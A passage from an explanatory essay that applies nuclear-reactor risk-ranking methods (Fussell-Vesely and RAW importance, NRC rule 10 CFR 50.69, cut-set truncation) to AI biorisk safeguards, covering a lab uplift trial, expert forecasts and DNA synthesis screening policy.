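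Whether it is the best place to spend money depends, as with the pumps and the valve, on the kind of improvement available. Halving any one of the probabilities would reduce the risk equally, so an analyst would have to compare costs. But subtracting 0.01 from the probability for laboratory work would cut the risk by 20%, compared with 2% for planning.

National security analysts often use a formula with the same property. *Converging Risks* (2026), by the think tank Federation of American Scientists, defines risk as threat × vulnerability × consequence and counts intent and capability as parts of threat. Halving any of the three factors halves the product, so the formula gives no reason to work on one factor before another.

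A bottleneck outside a company also leaves the ranking of the company's own safeguards unchanged. Multiplying every route in Anthropic's tree by the same number changes neither the FV nor the RAW of refusal training, vetting or the classifiers. But tightening an outside bottleneck can reduce the risk more than perfecting a safeguard inside the company. With the open-weight model included, perfect classifiers lowered the tree's total of 0.060 by 0.0028. Halving the chance of success at a later step that every misuser has to take would be equivalent to lowering the total by 0.030, more than ten times as much.

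### Laboratory skill

Laboratory work may be the stage least likely to succeed because much of the skill is tacit, learned by doing rather than by reading. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models help novices with this work. The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a real laboratory on tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus. They received safety training but no technical instruction, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

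Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, the main outcome, as did five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference well within chance. The models seemed to help with parts of the work. The success rate in growing cells was 68.8% with AI and 55.3% without, which just missed statistical significance, and people with AI got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

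After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI raises the success rate on a typical task by a factor of 1.42. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from a small decrease to more than a doubling. If laboratory skill were a pure bottleneck, the risk would change by the same factor.

The estimate is for one task. In the pooled model, the gain for the whole sequence of three tasks is 1.32, below the 2.9 that would come from mistakenly cubing the single-task estimate. One likely reason is that a person who is good at one task tends to be good at the next.

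Hong and colleagues sized their trial for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they observed, it was too small, with only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They also supplied the materials and equipment, so their result covers the laboratory stage but not acquisition, and they did not ask participants to combine the separate tasks into one project.

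The models are an even bigger limitation. The trial began with Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 became available only in its final weeks. Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic rates CB-1, came out in 2026. SecureBio and RAND analyzed the participants' chats and found that the models often gave incorrect advice, so tacit knowledge was not the only obstacle (listed by Homeland Security News Wire, November 2026). The result is therefore less reassuring, because developers can correct wrong advice in a newer model more easily than they can teach tacit skills.

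### Who needs the skill

Laboratory work is a bottleneck for every attacker, but a novice's chance of succeeding at it matters only for attacks by novices, because trained biologists already have the skill. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* by Parry, Williams and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies expert predictions, contains the numbers needed to roughly estimate how much of the risk depends on novices.

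They surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists about the trial. The median respondent had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. After learning the real results, 65 of them forecast the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage, given several hypothetical results of a repeat trial. The median forecast was 0.3% if 5% of novices with AI succeeded, 0.7% if 25% succeeded and 1.3% if 50% succeeded.

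In a pure chain, a fivefold increase in one step would multiply the risk by five, but here the forecast only a little more than doubled. The three forecasts lie close to a straight line that rises by about 0.02 percentage points for each extra point of novice success. Extending the line to zero novice success gives a remaining risk of about 0.2%. The FV of novice skill is then about (0.3 − 0.2) / 0.3, or one third, and by the formula from the first section its RAW is 1 + 0.33 × (1/0.05 − 1), or about 7, instead of the 20 expected in a pure chain. These figures are rough because they come from medians of opinions about imagined trials. A large remaining risk is plausible, however, because the question also counted accidental releases from laboratories.

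In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) models lone attackers who cause an epidemic. He divides people by skill into biology PhDs with laboratory experience, people with a science or engineering degree, and everyone else. For each group, he multiplies the number of people by the share who could do the laboratory work, the share whom nobody would stop, the share who would try in a given year, and the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic. He then adds up the results. Each group gives a separate cut set.

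The chance that an attack grows into an epidemic is about 20% for all three types of attacker, so it factors out, with an FV of 1 and a RAW of 5. Laboratory skill does not factor out, because Righetti puts it at 20% for the PhDs, 1% for the graduates and 0.1% for the rest. He then considers a scenario in which AI systems coach users in both laboratory work and planning, and raises the three figures to 40%, 11% and 1%. He also doubles the share of people who would try in the two less skilled groups. The stages thus affect each other, and a model that changed only the laboratory figure would understate the increase in risk.

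In this scenario, the PhDs' contribution doubles, while the contributions of the other two groups rise by factors of 22 and 20. Righetti's total rises only sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.05% a year, so the PhDs must account for roughly three quarters of the risk before AI coaching and only about a fifth afterwards. These shares are approximate because his totals come from simulations. They agree fairly well with the estimate that one third of the risk depends on novices, but the two results are not fully independent because Righetti is also a senior author of the laboratory trial.

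The six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed Righetti's model gave somewhat lower totals, rising from 0.1% to 0.6%. His 90% range for the scenario with AI coaching is 0.15% to almost 13%, so the structure of the calculation is more useful than its total.

### Screening of DNA orders

Acquisition is the other possible bottleneck that a safeguard could target. Many biological projects start with an order for synthetic DNA from a commercial supplier. A supplier that screens orders compares the sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, checks the customer, and then fills, delays or refuses the order. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* calls suppliers one of the few chokepoints between biological knowledge on a computer and the physical world. Screening works the same way whether the customer's advice came from Claude, an open-weight model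 or a textbook.

Anthropic has argued that material barriers are falling on their own, because DNA synthesis is getting cheaper and standard laboratory kits are easy to buy. This means the probability of getting through the acquisition step of the chain is rising, and screening is one way to lower it.

Companies have voluntarily screened nucleic acid orders since the mid-2000s (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*). The US government made screening a condition of federal research funding in April 2024, but in May 2025 a presidential order required agencies to revise or replace those rules, according to ASPR, the federal office for health preparedness. The replacement came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months late.

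The new U.S. policy on DNA screening requires anyone who receives federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers (Nuclear Threat Initiative, *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, 2026). Those suppliers must verify their customers, report flagged orders and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code) with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has checked. Benchtop machines that make DNA must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorized. Institutions that break the rules can lose their funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years.

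The policy takes full effect only in October 2027. It does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, and a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. A later administration could revise the policy, and NIST's part depends on funding. Bipartisan bills were pending in both chambers of Congress in mid-November 2026. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* describes Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar's bill, which would require screening by every supplier that sells to US customers and add audits and adversarial tests. The Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with leaders of American DNA manufacturers, signed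 an open letter supporting a legal screening requirement.

An American law would still cover only part of the market. ChinaTalk reports that China has about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers, and warns that one poorly regulated supplier can defeat the system for everyone. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, is more hopeful, because foreign suppliers that want American customers may adopt American rules without a treaty. She also describes parallel efforts in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand.

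In October 2025, a study in *Science* found that some protein sequences redesigned by AI could get past screening software in computer tests, according to the Hindustan Times article *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. The researchers did not show that the designs would be dangerous, and screening companies had sent out fixes before the study appeared. Suppliers therefore have to update the software regularly to keep the failure probability of screening low.

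### A route around the screening

Because of these gaps, screening is at best an imperfect bottleneck. Suppose screening has a 0.2 probability of failing to stop an attacker, who has a 0.05 probability of succeeding at everything else the attack needs (these figures are also invented). If every route must pass through screening, the risk is 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01. Screening then has an FV of 1 and a RAW of 5, and halving its failure probability would halve the risk to 0.005.

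Adding a route that avoids screening, with a probability of 0.004 for the whole attack, would raise the total to 0.014. Perfect screening would still leave 0.004, so the FV of screening would be 0.01 / 0.014, or 71%. Its RAW would drop to 0.054 / 0.014, or 3.9, and halving its failure probability would cut the risk by 36% instead of 50%. Its Birnbaum importance would remain 0.05.

| Screening fails | Risk on the screened route | Total risk | FV of screening |
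|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.010 | 0.014 | 71% |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.009 | 56% |
| 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.0065 | 38% |
| 0.01 | 0.0005 | 0.0045 | 11% |
| 0 | 0 | 0.004 | 0% |

Better screening alone can never reduce the total below 0.004. The two routes are equally likely when screening fails 8% of the time. Halving the screening failure rate reduces the risk more than halving the probability of the unscreened route only if the failure rate is above 8%. The table also assumes that attackers do not switch routes when screening improves, which makes screening look more effective than it would be if they did.

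The FV of 71% depends on how the analyst defined the events. If the tree had a single basic event covering both routes, "the attacker gets the material", its probability would have to be 0.28 to give the same total (0.28 × 0.05 = 0.014), and its FV would be 1. Any event becomes a bottleneck if its definition is wide enough. The narrower events are more useful to a regulator, because better software would reduce the probability of one and a wider law would reduce the probability of the other.

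Monrad and colleagues (2026) also separate coverage from detection in their 2030 targets. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, written for Sentinel Bio, which helped fund the laboratory trial, they want more than 80% of companies to screen orders and customers, and 90% of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Suppose that exactly 80% of companies screened, that 90% of those recognised dangerous sequences, and that a dangerous order went to a company at random. The order would reach a company without screening 20% of the time and get past one with screening 8% of the time, for a total of 28%. This happens to match the total in the example, but most of it now comes from the lack of coverage. Perfect detection would lower the 28% to 20%, while universal coverage would lower it to 10%.

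Someone planning an attack who knew which suppliers were lax would favor them. Another of the 2030 goals is therefore to keep it hard for bad actors to tell which suppliers screen.

### Forecasts with both safeguards in place

The Forecasting Research Institute has also asked experts about model safeguards and DNA screening together. For *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) recruited 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 top generalist forecasters. Of the experts, 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% had a doctorate. Participants estimated the probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, first unconditionally and then under 13 scenarios about what AI could do.

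According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, the median expert put the baseline at 0.3% a year. This rose to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which is about troubleshooting experiments, and to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The experts also forecast how two safeguards, separately and together, would change the 1.25% figure. One was to keep frontier models' weights closed and protect the models against jailbreaks. The other was for major economies to require DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. With both in place, the median forecast dropped to 0.4%.

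| Scenario for 2028 | Median expert forecast |
|---|---|
| No conditions | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team on the virology test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with model safeguards and mandatory screening | 0.4% |

Together, the two measures removed 68% of the forecast risk, or about nine tenths of the increase due to AI. If each measure acted on every route and let the same share of the risk through, that share would be about 57%, because 0.57 × 0.57 is about 0.32. But the combined figure is equally consistent with one measure producing most of the reduction.

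In any case, the separate effects of the two safeguards would not add up to their combined effect. In the five-stage chain, halving the chance of success at either acquisition or laboratory work removes half of the risk, but halving both removes three quarters. Joint importance quantifies this difference. If some routes escape both safeguards, as accidental releases would, the safeguards cannot reduce the risk from those routes.

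The forecasters' record is mixed. Most expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025, shortly after the survey. But forecasters greatly overestimated how much AI would help novices in the laboratory trial. The o3 result met the condition attached to the 1.5% forecast, yet the later panel that Parry and colleagues surveyed put the risk at 0.3%, and the median fell to 0.2% once the panelists knew the trial's result. The panels and questions differed slightly, but it seems people no longer believed that AI doing well on a knowledge test meant the risk had risen fivefold.

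Experts in discussions that the Federation of American Scientists (2026) held on AI and biology also supported combining model safeguards, access controls and synthesis screening. However, the 0.4% forecast assumes conditions that did not hold in November 2026. American screening rules covered only buyers with federal funding, and developers were still releasing capable models with open weights, which the forecast's first safeguard assumes they do not do.

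## How US reactors sort components by safety importance

A 2004 US regulation, 10 CFR 50.69, allows nuclear plant operators to rank equipment partly by FV and RAW and to relax the quality rules for components that rank low. The earlier examples needed only a ranking, but this rule also needs a cut-off below which components no longer get special care.

### Strict rules for equipment that hardly matters

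The NRC built its older rules around a fixed list of accidents that every plant must withstand, such as the rupture of a large pipe. Equipment needed in those accidents counts as "safety-related" and gets special treatment, which means extra testing, documentation, staff qualifications and independent oversight. *Risk-Informed Categorization and Treatment of Structures, Systems and Components* (2004), the notice that introduced the new rule, explains that the NRC often imposed these requirements when direct tests could not show that a component would work in an accident.

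The safety-related label doesn't reflect how much a component contributes to risk. Once operators had done a PRA for each US plant, they found that some safety-related equipment made little difference to safety and that some equipment without the label mattered a good deal, according to the *10 CFR 50.69 SSC Categorization Guideline* (2005) from the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association. SSC stands for structures, systems and components.

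The South Texas Project, a nuclear plant, was the first to challenge the old rules. In March 1996 its operator asked to vary its quality assurance with each component's importance, and the NRC agreed in November 1997. The change helped less than the operator had hoped because replacements for low-ranked parts, though free of the full quality programme, still had to meet separate rules on earthquakes, harsh environments, and boilers and pressure vessels. In July 1999 the operator asked for a single exemption from many of the special treatment rules, which the NRC approved in August 2001. The NRC cites the problems with the 1997 programme as a principal reason for changing the regulations for all plants.

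The resulting rule is voluntary. An operator can apply it to one system at a time, but has to classify the whole system. Otherwise the operator could overlook a function that a component performs for other parts of the system.

### The four classes

The old label stays, and the new ranking divides each side of it in two. This gives four risk-informed safety classes, or RISC.

| Class | Old label | New ranking | Treatment |
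|---|---|---|---|
| RISC-1 | safety-related | significant | special treatment continues |
| RISC-2 | not safety-related | significant | operator must maintain the functions that the risk analysis relies on |
| RISC-3 | safety-related | low | special treatment ends, and broader requirements replace it |
| RISC-4 | not safety-related | low | no new requirements |

The savings come from RISC-3, because an operator can buy and test these components under less demanding rules. The operator cannot remove them from the plant, and the NRC still expects them to function in an accident, though with less assurance than before. RISC-2 adds attention to equipment that the old rules left out.

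The burden of proof is on the operator. A safety-related component stays in RISC-1 unless someone can justify moving it to RISC-3.

### The cut-offs

The numbers come from NEI's guideline, NEI 00-04, which the NRC accepted for trial use in May 2006 with some clarifications. The operator starts with a PRA of accidents that begin inside the plant while it runs at power, and outside reviewers must have checked it. The main top event is damage to the reactor core, and analysts estimate its frequency per year. The operator then repeats the ranking for a large early release of radioactive material.

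A component counts as a candidate for the significant classes if it exceeds any of three cut-offs:

- Its FV, summed over all the basic events that represent it, is above 0.005.
- The highest RAW among its own basic events is above 2.
- The highest RAW among the common-cause events that include it is above 20.

NEI's worked example is a valve, A, which has two similar valves, B and C, alongside it.

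| Basic event | FV | RAW | Common-cause RAW |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fails to open | 0.002 | 1.7 | |
| A fails to remain closed | 0.00002 | 1.1 | |
| A is closed for maintenance | 0.0035 | 1.7 | |
| A, B and C all fail to open | 0.004 | | 54 |
| A and B fail to open | 0.0007 | | 5.6 |
| A and C fail to open | 0.0006 | | 4.9 |
| Result for valve A | 0.01082 (sum) | 1.7 (highest) | 54 (highest) |
| Cut-off | 0.005 | 2 | 20 |

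Valve A exceeds both the FV cut-off and the common-cause cut-off, and either alone would make it significant. The common-cause event also makes B and C significant, whatever their own numbers are.

The formula that links RAW and FV gives the probabilities behind this table. Valve A fails to open about once in 350 attempts, while all three valves fail together about once in 13,000. The joint failure is about 38 times rarer but has twice the FV, because it disables the backups too. Without the common-cause events, valve A's FV would be 0.0055. If the operator then cut the valve's maintenance time by a fifth, its FV would fall to about 0.0048 and the valve would drop below every cut-off. For this reason, NEI tells operators to consider adding a common-cause event wherever the PRA lacks one.

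NEI took the cut-offs from earlier applications rather than deriving them, but the same formula shows how the first two work together. RAW is above 2 when FV × (1/p − 1) is above 1, or equivalently when FV is above p / (1 − p). For a small failure probability p, this threshold is almost equal to p. A basic event is therefore significant if its FV exceeds the smaller of 0.005 and its own probability.

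The two cut-offs are equivalent for an event with a probability of about one in 200. For more likely events, only the FV cut-off matters. Most AI safeguards fall in this group because they fail far more often than one time in 200. For rarer events, the RAW cut-off is easier to reach. A component that fails one time in 10,000 reaches it with an FV of only 0.0001, so the rule catches equipment that contributes almost nothing to current risk because it is so reliable.

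If a component falls below all three cut-offs, the operator reruns the PRA under different assumptions before it can be ranked low. The operator sets all the human error probabilities to their 95th percentile values and then to their 5th, does the same for the common-cause probabilities, and sets maintenance time to zero. Lowering a probability can be as informative as raising it. If operators' mistakes account for most of the risk, each pump's share is small, and it grows when the mistakes are assumed to be rarer.

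### Fires, earthquakes and other hazards

The operator also ranks each component separately for fires, earthquakes, other external hazards such as tornadoes and floods, and accidents while the reactor is shut down. NEI keeps these apart because analysts tend to make more pessimistic assumptions about fires and earthquakes than about failures inside the plant, so adding the risks together first could hide an important component.

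For example, suppose internal failures damage the core on average once in 100,000 years, and a valve has an FV of 0.008 for that risk. The valve plays no role in fires. If a cautious analyst estimates that fires damage the core twice in 100,000 years, the valve's share of the combined risk falls to 0.0027, which is below the cut-off, although the valve itself has not changed.

NEI does use a combined figure, but only as a second opinion. It weights a component's FV for each hazard by that hazard's share of the core damage frequency. For RAW, it weights the excess over 1 in the same way. Suppose a pump has these (invented) results:

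| Hazard | Core damage frequency per year | FV | RAW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal events | 0.00001 | 0.002 | 1.5 |
| Fire | 0.000002 | 0.012 | 4.0 |
| Combined | 0.000012 | 0.0037 | 1.9 |

The pump is significant for fires but not for internal events or in the combined figures, so the operator's expert panel may decide to rank it low. If fires caused core damage as often as internal events do, the combined FV would be 0.007 and the combined RAW 2.75, and the pump would be significant. A component that is significant for internal events stays significant regardless of the combined figures.

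Some plants have no PRA for fires or earthquakes, only simpler screening studies. These studies do not produce importance measures, so every component they rely on to keep risk low counts as significant. Operators with weaker analysis therefore get less regulatory relief, a principle the NRC adopted. AI developers rarely have good failure probabilities, so they could apply the same principle and treat each safeguard as important until someone has estimated how much it matters.

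### Counting the backups

A safety-related component that ranks low on all of these tests must still pass a defence-in-depth check, which uses no importance measures. Defence in depth is the NRC's policy of never relying on a single safeguard. The analyst assumes that the component and any identical low-ranked ones in its system do not work, and looks at what remains to prevent core damage. The more often an accident is likely to begin, the more backup the plant must still have. In the table below, a train is a complete line of equipment that can do the job by itself.

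| How often the accident begins | Example | Backup that must remain |
|---|---|---|
| More than once in 10 years | reactor trip | three different trains, or two systems with built-in redundancy |
| Once in 10 to 100 years | relief valve sticks open | one train and one redundant system |
| Once in 100 to 1,000 years | loss of one direct-current power supply | two different trains |
| Less than once in 1,000 years | large pipe break | one redundant automatic system |

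NEI applies this to the low-pressure core spray pumps of a boiling water reactor, which replace cooling water after a large pipe break. Another automatic system with at least two trains can do the same job, which satisfies the last row. The reactor also has enough other ways to supply water in the three more frequent accidents, so the pumps keep their low ranking.

The table amounts to a probability calculation. Suppose that each train fails independently one time in 100, that a redundant system has two trains, and that reactor trips happen once a year. At the upper end of each frequency band, the yearly chance that an accident begins and all the backups fail is between one in ten million and one in a million. The exception is the second option in the first row, two redundant systems, where the chance is one in 100 million. The table allows lower-order cut sets when the first event is rarer.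 A similar table could be useful for AI safeguards because filling it in requires only a rough idea of how often people attempt each kind of misuse.

A second list of questions covers the containment building, which holds in radioactive material if the core is damaged. For instance, a component is significant if it helps close certain pipes more than two inches wide that open directly into the building.

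### The expert panel

A panel of plant staff makes the final decision. It needs at least five experts, who together cover plant operations, design engineering, safety analysis, systems engineering and PRA. NEI expects the operator to train them in the limits of the plant's PRA and in how to interpret importance measures. The panel aims for consensus and records disagreements, but a simple majority is enough.

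The panel has more freedom to raise a component's ranking than to lower it. It can move any component up to the significant classes if operating experience suggests that the PRA is missing something. It can rank a component low despite evidence of its importance only when that evidence comes from a PRA for fires, earthquakes, other external hazards or shutdown, or from the reruns with changed assumptions. It cannot overrule the internal-events PRA, the screening studies or the check on backups. If it thinks the analysts got something wrong there, it can only send the component back for a new evaluation.

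### Making every low-ranked component worse

These tests assess components one at a time, but the rule relaxes the treatment of hundreds or thousands together. The last calculation therefore raises the failure probabilities of all the low-ranked components at once. NEI suggests multiplying them by three to five.

The increase depends on how many low-ranked components share a cut set, because tripling two probabilities multiplies their product by nine. Suppose the core damage frequency is 1 in 100,000 per year, cut sets with one low-ranked component make up 2% of it, and cut sets with two make up 0.5%.

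| Factor | Cut sets with one | Cut sets with two | Increase in core damage frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.5% | none |
| 3 | 6% | 4.5% | 8% |
| 5 | 10% | 12.5% | 20% |

The pairs start with a quarter of the weight of the single components and overtake them at a factor of four. If the calculated increase in core damage frequency is above the NRC's limit, the operator has to lower the FV cut-off, for example to 0.0025, and rank everything again. The cut-off is therefore provisional until the increase is within the limit.

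The choice of factor leaves room for judgement. NEI asks that the operator's monitoring be able to detect a decline in reliability of that size. If a plant tests its low-ranked valves 400 times a year and one test in 500 fails, it would expect about four failures in five years. If the failure rate tripled, it would expect 12, which a maintenance team would notice. But in a single year the expected numbers are 0.8 and 2.4, and chance could easily hide the difference.

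NEI considers it extremely unlikely that so many components would get worse together, and calls the test conservative. That is plausible for ordinary wear but less convincing for a change in treatment, because the rule allows an operator to relax purchasing and testing for all of these components, and a bad supplier or a poor inspection routine could affect many of them. PRAs normally include common causes within a system but leave out those between systems, on the grounds that different designs and operating conditions make them negligible. Looser purchasing rules, however, would apply across systems. An administrative decision can also be a common cause, as when the misapplied setting switched off both blocking and logging for Anthropic's contractors.

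### The advisory committee's objections

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), a group of outside experts that advises the NRC, had raised several of these problems while the agency was still planning the rule. The Commission asked it in December 1999 to evaluate the importance measures, and it replied in February 2000 with *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments*. The committee preferred to judge a decision by its effect on the core damage frequency, but it accepted that this effect was hard to calculate for special treatment and that importance measures were a substitute. AI developers are in a similar position, since they can rarely tell how much an extra round of testing lowers a classifier's failure probability.

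The committee had three main objections. One was that analysts usually calculate importance for single components, while a decision may affect a group. A hundred components with an FV of 0.004 would each fall below the cut-off, but together they would account for 40% of the risk if no two shared a cut set. NEI's answer is to raise the failure probabilities of all the low-ranked components at once. This is a good test of that group, but a planner choosing between several groups needs other measures.

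The committee also warned that a PRA with gaps distorts the measures. An analysis that leaves out fires, shutdown periods or human mistakes makes everything else look more important than it is, and leaving out fires makes fire protection equipment look useless. NEI's separate rankings for each hazard cover only the hazards that analysts have identified. A single ranking for an AI system would need the same care, because an analyst who left out weight theft would give weight security no importance.

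The third objection was that the cut-offs were arbitrary. The committee cited applications that classed a component as highly significant if its FV was above 0.005 and its RAW above 2, if its FV was above 0.1, or if its RAW was above 100. A component with an FV of 0.001 and a RAW of 50 is not in the top class under those rules, but it is significant under NEI's, which require only one of the two measures to be high. Some operators gave more weight to RAW than to FV, and the committee said it was not known how such choices related to the core damage frequency.

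Another weakness is that FV and RAW are both relative to the plant's total risk, so a component can lose its significance because the rest of the plant is more dangerous. Suppose a component accounts for core damage 6 times in 100 million years. At a plant with a total core damage frequency of 1 in 100,000 per year, its FV is 0.006 and it counts as significant. At a plant with twice the total risk, its FV is 0.003, and the operator can relax its treatment unless its RAW is above the cut-off. Anthropic's classifiers lost most of their FV in the same way when an open-weight model was added to the tree. The last calculation reduces this problem at reactors because it compares the increase in core damage frequency with the NRC's limits.

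Specialists had been arguing about these measures for some years. The works the committee cited included a 1998 article by Cheok, Parry and Sherry on the use of importance measures in regulation, and "supplemental viewpoints" that Vesely published in the same volume of the journal. Vesely, who had helped create FV, RAW and RRW, also published reservations that year about mechanical engineers' plans to inspect and test reactor parts according to risk.

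The committee did not ask the NRC to drop the measures. Because any choice of criteria would be somewhat arbitrary, it relied on the expert panel, provided the panel knew the method's limits and saw the results of alternative methods. NEI's guideline follows much of this advice through the panel's training and the reruns of the PRA, but it does not require an operator to try a different method.

### Choosing components by success path

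ACRS was not surprised to learn that some operators were already using an alternative, Top Event Prevention Analysis, which does without importance measures. It uses the system's path sets, or success paths, to decide which components deserve special care. Engineers had applied it to choose which check valves and air-operated valves to test. The committee thought it might have advantages for defence in depth.

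In the pump example, an operator could choose the path through pump 1, the more reliable pump, and give special care only to that pump and the valve. Even if pump 2 always failed, the probability of the water stopping would be 1 − (0.9 × 0.99), or 0.109.

The tree for Anthropic's safeguards has three success paths if it leaves out the open-weight model. The table below shows, for each path, the chance that a determined misuser gets through if every safeguard outside that path has failed.

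| Path | Chance that the path fails |
|---|---|
| Weight security, refusal training | 0.30 |
| Weight security, vetting, classifiers | 0.07 |
| Weight security, vetting, enforcement | 0.22 |

On these invented numbers, Anthropic would hold weight security, vetting and the classifiers to the highest standard. Refusal training has the highest FV, but Anthropic would leave it out because it fails too often to rely on. The three chosen safeguards also have the highest RAW. Unlike a RAW ranking, the success path guarantees that the protected safeguards are enough by themselves if they all work.

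The method also requires an arbitrary choice of how many paths to protect. Protecting only one leaves no margin if a safeguard on it fails, while protecting all three would require special care for every safeguard in the tree.

### New reactor rules in 2026

Part 53, a set of NRC licensing rules for advanced reactors, extends the idea of matching rules to risk. The NRC finalized it in March 2026 (Nuclear News, *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule*, 2026), and it took effect on 29 April as an optional route to a licence (PolicyRisk, *NRC Speeds Up Approval for Sci-Fi Nuclear Reactors*, 2026). Its equipment classes include "safety-related" and "non-safety-related but safety-significant" (regulations as published by CustomsMobile), and the second is close to RISC-2. Because Part 53 is a separate, optional route, operators licensed under the older Part 50 can go on using 50.69.

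The other change is still a proposal. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) reported in early July on a package that the agency drew up in response to a presidential order of May 2025. The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* proposes a new Appendix T to Part 50, a voluntary alternative to the existing quality assurance criteria in Appendix B for applicants that meet certain conditions. Applicants using it would grade their quality assurance according to each component's contribution to safety and risk, and the NRC would stop overseeing some of their suppliers.

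Appendix T would not directly amend 50.69, which is not on the NRC's list of regulations that need matching changes for quality assurance. Under 50.69, an operator removes low-ranked components from Appendix B and several other rules at once, while under Appendix T an applicant would adjust only the level of quality assurance. South Texas tried a similar change to quality assurance in 1997 and found that the rules still in force removed much of the benefit. The new package may avoid part of that problem because it would also allow alternatives to more of the NRC's engineering code requirements.

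The NRC estimates that the whole package would save the agency and industry a net $1.86 billion before discounting, or $802 million at a 7% discount rate. The estimate covers many unrelated changes, including longer licences and new siting rules, so it is a poor measure of the value of ranking components.

A December 2025 schedule published by the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) called for a proposal in February 2026 and a final rule on 23 November. The proposal came more than four months late. According to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule*, the NRC in October described a different regulation, on reusing test data from government reactor projects, as its first major change to reactor rules under the presidential order. Appendix T was therefore not yet final at that point.

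The advisory committee will have less opportunity to comment on such changes. On 17 November 2026 the NRC published a rule that limits the committee to reviews required by law and to safety issues that are "novel or noteworthy", as The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports. The rule also ends the committee's right to recommend a new regulation and receive an answer within 90 days. It takes effect in February 2027 unless the agency receives significant objections by 17 December. The Commission can still ask the committee for a particular study, as it did before the letter of 2000.

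## A reactor risk model recalculated without cut-offs

The FV and RAW cut-offs that US reactor operators use depend on a list of cut sets, which is rarely complete for a whole plant. A model with 10,000 basic events has about 50 million possible pairs and 167 billion possible triples. Most are not cut sets, but there are still far too many cut sets for a program to list. According to *Various Ways to Quantify BDMPs* (2020), RiskSpectrum, a widely used PRA program, can produce hundreds of thousands of minimal cut sets from tens of thousands of basic events, and it relies on a truncation threshold to do so.

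In *Can We Trust PSA?*, Epstein and Rauzy (2010) tested the effect of such shortcuts by recalculating a reactor model exactly. PSA (probabilistic safety assessment) is another name for PRA. The article first appeared in a journal in 2005 as "Can we trust PRA?", according to Open-PSA's *Bibliography*.

### How a program discards cut sets

A PRA program builds each cut set one event at a time, multiplying the probabilities as it adds events. Since no probability is above one, adding an event can never make the product larger. Once the product falls below the threshold, the program drops the unfinished cut set and every cut set that could have been built from it.

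Suppose, using invented numbers, that a plant loses outside power once in 20 years (0.05 per year), its main generator fails to start one time in 100, and its spare generator is out for maintenance a tenth of the time. The product is 0.00005 per year. A steam-driven pump can still keep the core safe with water from a tank, unless the tank ruptures, which has a probability of 10⁻⁸. Including the rupture lowers the product to 5 × 10⁻¹³ per year, so a program with a threshold of 10⁻¹² would discard this cut set.

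One cut set that small hardly matters if the core damage frequency is 10⁻⁵ per year, or once in 100,000 years, but many of them can add up. In an example from Epstein and Rauzy, a program keeps a thousand cut sets of 10⁻⁹ and discards a million of 10⁻¹¹. The kept cut sets total 10⁻⁶ and the discarded ones 10⁻⁵, so the program reports only one eleventh of the risk.

Analysts guard against this with a convergence check. They lower the threshold by a factor of ten, run the model again and repeat until the total stops rising. In the NRC's *Official Transcript of Proceedings* (2007), Ken Canavan of the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) said most of the models he had examined converged at thresholds between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁹. One NRC performance index called for a threshold seven powers of ten below the core damage frequency, or 10⁻¹² for a frequency of 10⁻⁵.

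### Diagrams that need no threshold

The check shows that the total has stopped changing, but an analyst needs an exact answer to know whether that total is correct. The textbook formula for the probability that at least one of n cut sets occurs has 2ⁿ − 1 terms, far too many to compute for thousands of cut sets. *Notes on Computational Uncertainties in Probabilistic Risk/Safety Assessment* (2018) explains that computer scientists strongly believe no method can solve every such problem quickly.

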